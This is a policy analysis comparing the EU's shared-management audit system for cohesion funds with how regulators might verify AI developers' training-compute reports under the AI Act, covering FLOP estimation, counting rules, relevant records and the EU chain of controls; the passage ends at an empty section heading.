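# Auditing AI developers' control systems to verify training-compute reports: what the EU's shared management of funds can teach

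## Shared management and compute reporting: the two systems compared

The European Union spends more than half of its budget through shared management. National and regional authorities choose projects, pay them and check their claims. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reimburses the member states and remains accountable for the money, though it inspects few of the projects itself. It relies on each member state's control system, meaning the staff, rules, records and checks an organisation uses to make sure its own figures are right.

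AI regulation uses a more limited version of the same arrangement. EU law attaches safety duties to AI models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation. The developer runs the training, keeps the records, calculates the amount of computation and reports it to the Commission. Could the Commission check these figures the way it checks EU spending, by auditing the developer's control system? Answering that requires combining public auditors' work on EU funds with a separate, newer technical literature on measuring and verifying computation.

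### Who spends the EU's money and who answers for it

National governments draw up the plans for funds under shared management and do most of the auditing, as the Netherlands Court of Audit explains, and EU bodies carry out further checks. The best example is cohesion policy, the EU's spending on narrowing the gaps between its regions. It pays for transport links, research, support for small companies and employment schemes. For 2014–2020 it came to €359 billion, or 34% of the EU budget, according to *An overview of the assurance framework*, a review by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. Pandemic money added another €50.4 billion.

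The EU assigns each member state its share of the funds at the start of a seven-year period, and the member states divide the money among programmes, of which there were more than 400. A town or a company with a project usually pays its costs first and then claims them back, with evidence. The managing authority that selected the project checks the claim, and an independent audit authority later tests a sample. Once a year the member state sends the Commission its accounts and the auditors' opinion on them. The Commission pays what it owes if it concludes that the accounts are complete, accurate and true.

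Under the EU treaties, the Commission is still responsible for implementing the budget, and every year the European Parliament decides whether to grant it discharge, which is formal approval of how it did so. When a regional ministry approves an ineligible project, the Commission has one more error to answer for, even if it has never heard of the project.

The Commission does not inspect every claim itself, mainly because a single inspection takes so much work. An auditor has to establish that the rules allowed each cost, that the beneficiary ran a proper tender, and that the grant did not break the EU's limits on state aid. Even the European Court of Auditors, whose main business is this kind of checking, examined only 1,157 cohesion transactions over six years. The Commission would have to check every claim in every programme. Most of that work would repeat what national auditors had already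 done, and towns and companies would have to produce the paperwork each time. Without these inspections, the Commission is, in the Court's words, "to some extent dependent on the proper functioning of member state authorities".

Member states have their own reason to check spending carefully, because they usually pay part of each project's cost and so lose money when it is wasted. During the pandemic the EU temporarily offered to pay 100%, and the Court warned that this might weaken national authorities' incentive to check. How much the system can rely on trust depends partly on who loses when a check fails. This will matter for AI developers, who lose nothing when their compute figure is too low.

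### The single audit and its conditions

This system rests on the principle of single audit, in which each level of control builds on the one before. The European Parliament asked the Court of Auditors in April 2002 whether the EU could adopt such a model, according to the preamble of the European Court of Auditors' *Advies Nr. 2/2004* (2004), the Dutch version of the Court's reply. The English version, *Opinion No. 2/2004* (2004), appeared in the EU's Official Journal in April 2004. The Court endorsed the idea, with preconditions. The European Commission adopted a roadmap towards an integrated control framework in June 2005, and cohesion policy has used single audit since 2007.

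The name is a little misleading, since several auditors may still check the same claim. The principle rules out starting again from nothing at each level. The Commission may take assurance from a national auditor's work, "provided that this work is reliable and accurate", as the Court puts it in its later review. Without that condition, the Commission would be passing on whatever the member states had told it.

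The preconditions of 2004 come to this:

1. Everyone who carries out controls works to a common standard, coordinates with the others, and documents and reports the results openly enough for the rest of the chain to rely on them.
2. The underlying rules are clear, unambiguous and no more complicated than necessary.
3. Controls form a chain in which each level has its own objectives and takes account of the others' work. Above a certain amount, a claim comes with an independent audit certificate and report.
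4. The Commission sets minimum requirements for control systems, and those systems include ways of finding and correcting their own weaknesses as well as errors in individual transactions.

The European Court of Auditors is an external auditor, outside the chain of controls. It does not have to accept anyone's earlier work, so it can check whether the chain works. Its findings are a reason not to treat shared management as proven, because it still estimates that the error rate in cohesion spending is above the 2% the rules tolerate.

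### Auditing controls and inspecting directly

Suppose a town claims €200,000 for resurfacing a road. In a direct inspection, the auditor opens that file, matches the invoices to bank payments, reads the tender documents and may visit the road. A controls audit starts with the managing authority that approved the claim. The auditor checks whether the authority's checklist covers tenders, whether staff followed it and whether anybody reviewed their work. The auditor then repeats some of the authority's checks from the original evidence to see whether the results match.

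Inspecting a road directly gives the auditor evidence about that road. A controls audit supports a broader but conditional conclusion, that if the checks work, the claims that went through them are probably right. It provides no evidence about transactions that bypassed the checks. In practice auditors combine the two methods. The EU's audit authorities test both the control system and a sample of claims, partly because the sample is good evidence of whether the controls worked.

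For AI, an auditor using direct inspection would recalculate the compute used to train one model, either from the chip logs or from the model's size and the amount of training data. An auditor of controls would check whether the developer registers every large training job, whether someone outside the training team adds up the total, and whether an outsider who repeats the calculation gets the same result.

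### Training compute and the threshold

Training an AI model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Each one, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total count. The EU's main compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about 640 years to do that many, at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples. Ten thousand of them would need a little over three weeks.

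*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, gives four reasons to regulate by training compute. It tracks, at least roughly, what models can do. Developers can estimate it before a model exists. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies with money. Finally, outsiders, including the firms that supply the computing power, can check it, possibly without seeing anything proprietary. This last reason is the one that needs proof, because it describes what could happen with the right access and records.

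The same study acknowledges that training compute is less closely linked to capability than it was, as developers improve models in other ways, for instance by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. It also acknowledges that frequent updates make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny.

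The EU's threshold no longer does that. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page has described the threshold as "currently under review". The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

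### What developers have to report

The AI Act creates two separate duties to produce a compute figure, and they differ in who sees it.

Notification is the more visible of the two. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise, which places it in the AI Act's class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission learns of such a model another way, it may classify the model itself.

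The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add detail to the notification procedure. Because developers plan large training runs and allocate chips to them well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission. If it is below, the developer keeps tracking compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training counts towards the same total. The notification should state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act as the guidelines interpret it.

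The other duty is documentation, which applies at a much lower compute threshold. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep a technical file, which according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* includes the computational resources used to train the model, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer provides the file only on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

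The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, but the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described as the end of a grace period.

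The United States required compute reporting before the EU did, then dropped the requirement at federal level. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same 10^26 threshold for a different purpose, to determine which developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents. A developer covered by SB 53 still has to know its compute, at least to establish that the law applies.

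### Compute reporting against the conditions of 2004

Measured by the Court's preconditions for single audit, the European compute regime is at an early stage.

There is no common standard for measuring compute yet. A developer may use any method, so long as it judges, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Article 53 empowers the Commission to prescribe methods that would allow "comparable and verifiable documentation" of compute and energy use. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that energy reporting, at least, was among the items the Commission planned to put aside for 2026.

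The rules are also somewhat ambiguous. The Act counts computation "cumulatively", across everything meant to improve the model before release, and the Commission has declined to write an exhaustive list of what counts because training methods change too fast. That decision is reasonable, but two honest developers could still reach different totals for the same model, and an auditor cannot call a figure wrong until somebody has settled what it should include.

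The notification consists of a compute figure and an explanation, and the guidelines do not ask for an independent audit certificate with it. They do expect developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. A control system could build on this documentation, but the guidelines set no minimum requirements for one. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance, comes closer to setting such requirements. Its signatories must assign named responsibility for risk oversight and risk assurance, among other roles, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out. But those roles concern the dangers a model poses, so a company could fill all of them without anyone checking the FLOP count.

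Shared management exists because there are far too many claims to inspect. If only tens of AI models cross the threshold, the Commission could recalculate the compute for every one instead of auditing developers' control systems. This is a strong objection for declared models, and a regulator with enough skilled people probably should inspect the most important figures directly. But the Commission has few such people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, and they also have to test models. By October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported. More staff would solve only part of the problem, because they could recalculate compute only for the models they knew about.

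### Two ways to under-report

A developer can declare a model but understate its training compute, or fail to declare the model at all. Erben and colleagues rightly treat verification of the two cases separately.

The first case is a reported figure that is too low. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data with a different model. Under the Commission's guidelines, both amounts count, including the compute used to generate text that the developer later discarded. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. If the developer leaves out the second amount, through bad faith or a narrow reading of the rules, the reported total falls below the threshold. An auditor who knows about the model can check the declared figure against the model's size, the amount of data, the number of chips and the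 weeks they ran, and the developer should have to explain any discrepancy.

Understating matters most near the threshold. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP gains little by reporting 3 × 10^26, since the same duties apply either way. It might gain something if it wanted to argue that its model was not among the most advanced, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. But a developer just above the threshold can avoid notifying by understating its compute slightly. The false figure is then in a technical file that the AI Office reads only if it asks for it, so to the Office the case looks much like one in which the developer declared nothing.

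If a developer does not declare a model, the auditor has no reported figure to check. In audit terms, this is a problem of completeness (whether a report omits anything it should include) rather than accuracy. One method that Erben and colleagues discuss, comparing two independent measurements of the same training run, works only if the auditor knows about the run. Two others, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips, can provide evidence from outside the developer's report and so do not have this limitation.

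A missing notification also does not prove an offence. The Act's duties fall on those who place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release. A company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house therefore arguably does not have to notify the Commission. An auditor who found such a training run would have to establish what it was for before calling it a breach.

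Completeness is much less of a problem in EU spending, because a town that wants its €200,000 has to put the road in a claim. Most errors are therefore in the declared claims, where auditors can draw samples and look for costs that are too high or ineligible. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits from reporting a lower compute figure or a shorter list, and even a careful sample from that list contains only what the developer chose to include.

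The EU's chain also divides the evidence and its checking among several parties. The town has its invoices, the contractor and the bank have their own records, and the audit authority that tests the claim is a public body independent of the one that approved it. At an AI developer, one company may write the training code, run the chips, keep the logs, decide which jobs belong to which model and prepare the report. The central difficulty is whether a regulator can rely on a developer's control system when the developer also holds the records needed to judge it.

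## How training compute is calculated and what records lie behind it

A large training run involves too many operations to count, so developers estimate the total. They can base the estimate on the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, or on the number of chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) accept either method. The two methods draw on different records, and outsiders have copies of only some of them.

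### Estimating from the model

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes them so that the model gets better at predicting tokens. Each token first goes through a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

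C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little above the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the same text, which account for a larger share of compute as texts get longer. The resulting underestimate is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation.

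Wrong inputs can cause far larger errors. D counts tokens again each time they are repeated in training. One model in the Commission's worked examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. P is also easy to get wrong, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. Only the active parameters belong in the formula, and using all of them would overstate the compute 23-fold.

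### Estimating from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. Suppose the developer trained the same 200-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 21.4 days, or 1.85 million seconds:

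16,384 × (1.85 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. H, the chip's peak performance, comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on the number format. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally in any format. A developer who trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak would therefore report about half the true compute.

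U, the share of peak performance that chips achieve, is the hardest term to get right. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%. Common monitoring software uses "utilisation" for the share of time a chip was doing any work at all. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still achieve only 40% of its peak. Using 95% instead of 40% in the formula would turn 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into 2.8 × 10^25.

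Developers often calculate U from the model instead. They multiply the tokens processed per second by 6 × P and divide by the chips' combined peak speed. This is a sensible measure of efficiency, but it means the hardware estimate always equals 6 × P × D. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a large gap can reveal an error. That works only if U comes from the chips' own counters. Otherwise, a developer who understates the number of tokens will understate both estimates by the same amount, and no gap will appear.

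### How far apart the two estimates can be

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. They also cite earlier work in which the methods agreed to within a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

Either gap could change the legal result for the 200-billion-parameter model. If one method gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gives half as much, the lower figure is 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. With the average gap, it is 8.6 × 10^24, also below the threshold.

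Averaging the two estimates does not settle whether training compute exceeds the Act's threshold, because Erben and colleagues recommend two different averages. In their main text, they recommend the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. For 1.2 × 10^25 and 8.6 × 10^24, this is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold. In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean, which gives 1.0 × 10^25, and the Act's presumption applies only above that figure. The inconsistency is probably an oversight, but a regulator would have to choose one of the two averages.

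The Commission's 30% margin is a share of the reported figure, so if a developer reports 1.2 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25. The true value is sure to be at or above the 10^25 threshold only if the reported figure is above about 1.4 × 10^25, and sure to be at or below it only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24. Between those two figures, an honest developer could be wrong about whether the law applies.

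If two estimates of the same run differ by more than a factor of about 1.86, an auditor can be certain that at least one is outside the permitted margin, because they cannot both be within 30% of the true value.

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error because developers may have trouble getting precise figures, for example when they estimate before training is complete. This is a good reason at the start of a run, but it is weaker at the end, when the logs exist. Erben and colleagues propose an initial notification, a more detailed one after training and another when the model is final. Under this scheme, the Commission could accept a rough forecast at first and still ask for a more precise final figure.

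### What goes into the total

The example so far covers a single training run, but a modern model is the product of many. According to the research group Epoch AI, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now use much more compute for other methods, and the rules for counting it can change the total more than any error in the formulas.

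The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so one model can have two correct totals. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it means cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model) counts towards the cumulative total if the data is not publicly accessible. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2 × P operations, where P is the number of parameters in the generating model. If a 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them, the developer must still count all the compute used to generate them, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who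 counted only the tokens it kept would report 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public data. This is practical, but a developer could apparently reduce its total by publishing the data it generated. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the generation of any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, since a company that buys such data gets the same benefit as one that makes it. They concede that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include, and the Commission followed the recitals.

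Reinforcement learning makes generation part of training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 × P operations for each training token, against 6 × P for the training. Counting only the parameter updates would then miss most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, choosing a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. They would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would be of little use for training another model.

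In its guidelines, the Commission excludes the compute used to train a grading model but does not mention the compute used to run one. The compute for running it should probably count under the Commission's general rule, since the scores shape the final model, but a developer could read the guidelines otherwise.

Abandoned runs are mostly excluded. Compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by people, such as failed experiments in generating data, does not count. These exclusions cover a great deal of computing, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of their larger model's final run at less than $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project, though the project total also includes staff and reusable research. An auditor therefore cannot expect a developer's computing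 bill to match its reported training compute. The auditor has to ask why each large job left out of the total was excluded, and whether a run described as an experiment later supplied data or parameters to the finished model.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission counts the compute used to run the teacher to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a paper on carbon accounting, draws the same line by analogy with recycled aluminium, in which a manufacturer counts the energy for reprocessing the metal but not the original smelter's emissions. For training compute, this rule leaves a gap, because a student could learn from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP and still have a total below 10^25.

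Copying parameters is treated differently from copying outputs. When a developer merges several models into one, the compute used for all of them counts, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each give a total of 10^26 FLOP. When a model reuses the parameters of several others, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest, here 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that the models' capabilities add up. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

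The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 × P operations per token, which would raise the example run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission excludes this recomputation, but the chips' counters include it, so the developer has to subtract it from any total based on those counters.

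Finally, training may have no clear end, because updates after release count towards the same total. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP that gets monthly updates of 3 × 10^23 would cross the threshold with the seventh update. No single training job would look large enough to matter, so an auditor could detect this only from a running total for the model. Different rules apply when another company updates the model, as Chen and colleagues did with Alibaba's.

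### Principles for a common standard

The *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends measurement principles that developers can apply consistently and objectively. Erben and colleagues build on these principles and propose three rules of their own.

Under one proposal, compute counts towards the threshold unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. When a technique is in doubt, its compute counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This is better than a list of techniques that count, because a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by inventing an unlisted method.

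They would also require both estimates, averaged as described above. Under the remaining rule, developers could leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if together these used less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so 20% makes little difference. That is fair for a model at 10^26 FLOP, but if the 200-billion-parameter model's total included 19% from minor techniques, leaving them out would reduce it from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold. It would be sensible to require full tracking for any model whose estimate is close to the threshold.

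They also warn against exempting techniques based on their purpose. Developers might want safety training exempted, but it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The Commission does exempt evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These tests do not improve the model, and counting them would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less.

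Whatever the counting rules, itemised figures are easier to check than a single total. For example, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research paper, reports a total of about 61,000 H100 hours, including about 1,000 for failed runs, calibration and pilots. Generating training tasks took another 3,500 hours, which are not in that total, and about $2,800 in fees for using other companies' models. A reader who prefers a different rule can add or remove any item except the fees, because nobody can convert dollars into FLOP without knowing how large the other companies' models are.

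### The records and who holds them

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), leading companies probably track compute meticulously to control costs and plan their infrastructure, and the main difficulty is sorting that compute by use. The table lists the main records and who usually has them.

| Record | What it provides | Who has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training configuration | P, the number format needed for H, and the planned number of tokens | The developer alone. If it publishes the model, anyone can count the parameters |
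| Data-loading logs | D, including repeats | The developer alone |
| Job scheduler logs | N and L for each job, and the job's name and owner | The developer, and the cloud company if it runs the scheduler |
| Chip telemetry | U, from counters on the chips | The developer. A cloud company may collect part of it |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours paid for, which set an upper limit on N × L | The developer and the cloud company |
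| Energy meters | A rough indication of how many chips were running and when | The data-centre operator and the electricity supplier |
| Invoices for outside models | Payments for synthetic data or grading | The developer and the seller |

Outsiders have very little of the information the model-based method needs. Erben and colleagues point out that architecture and dataset size are among a developer's most valuable secrets, which is one reason they prefer the hardware method for regulation. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long without learning anything about the model. H is public once the number format is known.

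The remaining input is utilisation, U. An outsider who knew that the developer had used 16,384 H100s for 21.4 days, but knew only that U was between 20% and 60%, would estimate the total at between 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer claimed 33% instead of 40%, its total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The developer may be the only one to hold the record of utilisation.

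Telemetry has practical limits too. When several programs share a chip, the usual measurements cannot show how much of its utilisation comes from each. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs from every chip. This would greatly reduce the amount of data involved, but the auditor would be checking the developer's summary. Repeating the calculation from the original evidence would require the developer to keep the underlying logs and let the auditor choose which to open.

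Cloud bills and electricity meter readings come from outside the developer but contain less detail. A cloud bill includes hours when the chips were idle, and a developer that trains in its own data centre, as Google does, has no outside cloud bill. The electricity supplier still meters the site, and 16,384 H100s can draw about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. But the reading covers the whole site and cannot separate the electricity used for training from that used to answer users' questions.

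Governments do not yet have a working way to check compute reports against these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the EU's rules and the revoked American order, which also required cloud companies to report large clusters. It finds that no regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs.

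The label that assigns a job to a model may be the most important record. A cloud company can see that a customer used 4,000 chips for nine days, but it generally cannot tell whether the job was a failed experiment, which does not count, or generated private training data for the next release, which does. That information is in job names, project codes and engineers' notes, all of which the developer writes. If someone relabels the job, the reported total will be wrong even though the chip count, running time and electricity bill are all correct.

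## The chain of checks, and who would fill each role at an AI developer

One mislabelled job can make a compute total wrong, so someone other than the engineer who labelled it has to check the label. The EU has the same problem with invoices and handles it through a chain of separate bodies. Regulation 2021/1060 sets the rules for 2021–2027, and its consolidated text is on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's online database of law. The chain is easiest to understand by following one claim, such as the town's €200,000 for resurfacing a road.

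### From the invoice to the assurance package

The town pays its contractor and records the payment under an accounting code separate from its other spending. It then sends a claim to the managing authority through an electronic system. The managing authority normally has 80 days to pay.

The managing authority also makes the first check. It must verify that the contractor did the work, that the town paid what it claims, and that the project followed the law and the grant conditions. For 2014–2020 money, it had to do this for every claim. Now it assesses the risks in writing beforehand and concentrates on the riskiest claims, so an ordinary road might get little attention. It must finish its checks before the yearly accounts go to the Commission, which can be after the town has received its money. It may delegate some of the work to another organisation (an intermediate body) under a written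 agreement, but it remains responsible for the result.

Staff in the accounting function then add the town's claim to others from the same programme and send the Commission a payment application, up to six times a year. They do not check anything with the town. Until 2021, a separate certifying authority had to confirm at this point that the spending was lawful. The EU dropped that step to reduce bureaucracy, according to Interact's *Roadmap for the assurance package 2021-2027* (2023), a guide for cross-border programmes. The managing authority's own staff may now do the accounting. The Commission pays 95% of the EU's share within 60 days, if it has the funds, and settles the rest after examining the accounts.

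The audit authority must be a public body and functionally independent of the bodies it audits. It runs system audits, which test whether the managing authority's checks work. It also checks a sample of projects against the original evidence and compares the accounts with the records behind them. If the road is in the sample, the auditors start with the files the managing authority already has and ask the town for more only if they need it. A project this small should have no more than one audit before the accounts for the year it finishes are submitted. The limit doesn't apply if fraud is suspected or if somebody needs to repeat the audit authority's work.

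By 15 February the member state sends the Commission the assurance package, which has four parts:

- the accounts for the year
- the management declaration, in which the managing authority vouches for the accounts and for its own controls
- the audit opinion, which covers the accounts, the legality of the spending and the control system
- the annual control report, in which the audit authority sets out the errors and weaknesses it found, the corrections, and the error rates that result

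Before sending the package, the member state has to remove spending it knows to be irregular and anything still under examination. If the auditors cannot yet tell whether the town ran a proper tender, the member state removes the €200,000 and can claim it in a later year once they are satisfied. It must also remove enough other spending to bring the residual error rate, the estimated share of spending still irregular after corrections, to 2%. Otherwise the Commission cannot admit the accounts. The Commission also will not admit new payment applications while a package is overdue.

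### What the Commission does with the package

Commission staff do a desk review of every package. They go through it with a standard checklist, compare it with what they know from other audits, and judge whether the reported error rate is consistent with the rest. Sometimes they also visit the audit authority and repeat a few of its checks. But in a desk review, the reviewer generally reads the audit authority's report about the road without seeing the invoice. The European Court of Auditors points out that desk reviews are not designed to find ineligible spending that national auditors missed.

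A compliance audit does go back to the invoice. After the desk reviews, the Commission ranks programmes and audit authorities by risk and visits the riskiest. It carried out 162 of these audits between 2017 and 2022. Its auditors read the audit authority's working papers, then re-perform a sample of its audits from the original evidence. Suppose the national auditor found no problem with the road project, but the Commission's auditor finds that the town never ran a tender. The €200,000 is then irregular, and the audit authority has missed something it should have caught, so the Commission may recalculate the error rate for the whole programme.

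Commission officials are legally entitled to all the records, documents and metadata they need, on any medium, and to copies in the format they ask for. They normally give 15 working days' notice of a visit and send their preliminary findings within three months.

A member state with good results gets lighter checks. If the Commission has confirmed for two years running that a programme's control system works and that its total error rate is 2% or below, the member state can rely on its ordinary national procedures for the first check. The audit authority can then check a sample of only 30 items, and the Commission only re-performs the audit authority's work, without visiting the town. The member state can lose these lighter checks if its results get worse.

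The European Court of Auditors is outside this system. It draws its own sample, mostly from spending that has already been through the national checks. Audit authorities had verified 1,077 of the 1,157 transactions it examined over six years. If it finds an error in one of those 1,077, at least two bodies have missed it. It also assesses the Commission's own reviews and the error figures the Commission publishes.

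### The yearly calendar

The accounting year runs from July to June. For the year that began in July 2024, the cycle looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025 | The accounting year, during which the member state sends payment applications |
| 31 July 2025 | Last day for the final payment application |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The authorities deduct any further irregular spending that comes to light |
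| 15 February 2026 | The assurance package is due (1 March in exceptional cases) |
| 31 May 2026 | The Commission must have satisfied itself that the accounts are complete, accurate and true |
| Before 1 July 2026 | The Commission pays the balance or recovers money, which counts as accepting the accounts |
| The next three calendar years | The Commission can still audit the spending, or later still if it suspects fraud |

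If the audit authority has reservations about the accounts, the Commission gives the member state a month to revise them. If the reservations remain and the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the Commission sets it.

If the town paid its contractor in September 2024, the Commission would accept the accounts about 21 months later. Under the 2014–2020 rules, the Commission needed almost two years from the end of an accounting year to reach a conclusion on the error rates. The Commission can tolerate such delays because it can recover the money. An AI developer may have released a model and replaced it in less time.

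### Describing and grading a control system

Each member state must keep an up-to-date written description of its control system. The description lists every body involved, with its tasks and resources, and shows how the bodies keep their functions separate. It also covers the electronic records and their security. Auditors use the description to plan their work, then test whether the system operates as described.

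They test it against 15 key requirements in Annex XI of the regulation. Ten apply to the managing authority and the accounting function, and include proper checks on claims, a complete audit trail and reliable electronic records. The other five apply to the audit authority, which has to be independent and to do its own audits properly. The European Commission's *Methodological note for the assessment of management and control systems* breaks each requirement down into smaller criteria and explains the four grades:

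1. The system works well and needs minor improvements at most.
2. It works but needs some improvement. The auditors make recommendations, and the weaknesses are not serious.
3. It works only partially, and serious weaknesses put EU money at risk. The auditors recommend substantial changes.
4. It essentially does not work, and the auditors recommend radical reform.

Seven of the 15 requirements are essential, including the checks on claims, the audit trail and the audits of projects. A programme has what the regulation calls a "serious deficiency" if any essential requirement gets a 3 or a 4, or if two or more of the others do. The Commission can then hold up payments, suspend them or reduce the funding, depending partly on whether the member state fixes the system.

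Auditors do not average the grades. A managing authority with excellent computers and poor checks on claims cannot get better than a 3 overall. Auditors may consider compensating strengths only when they grade the whole system, and only if they have evidence of those strengths. This rule would suit compute reporting well, because a developer could keep excellent logs of the jobs it chose to record and leave out others.

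### Accreditation before payment in agriculture

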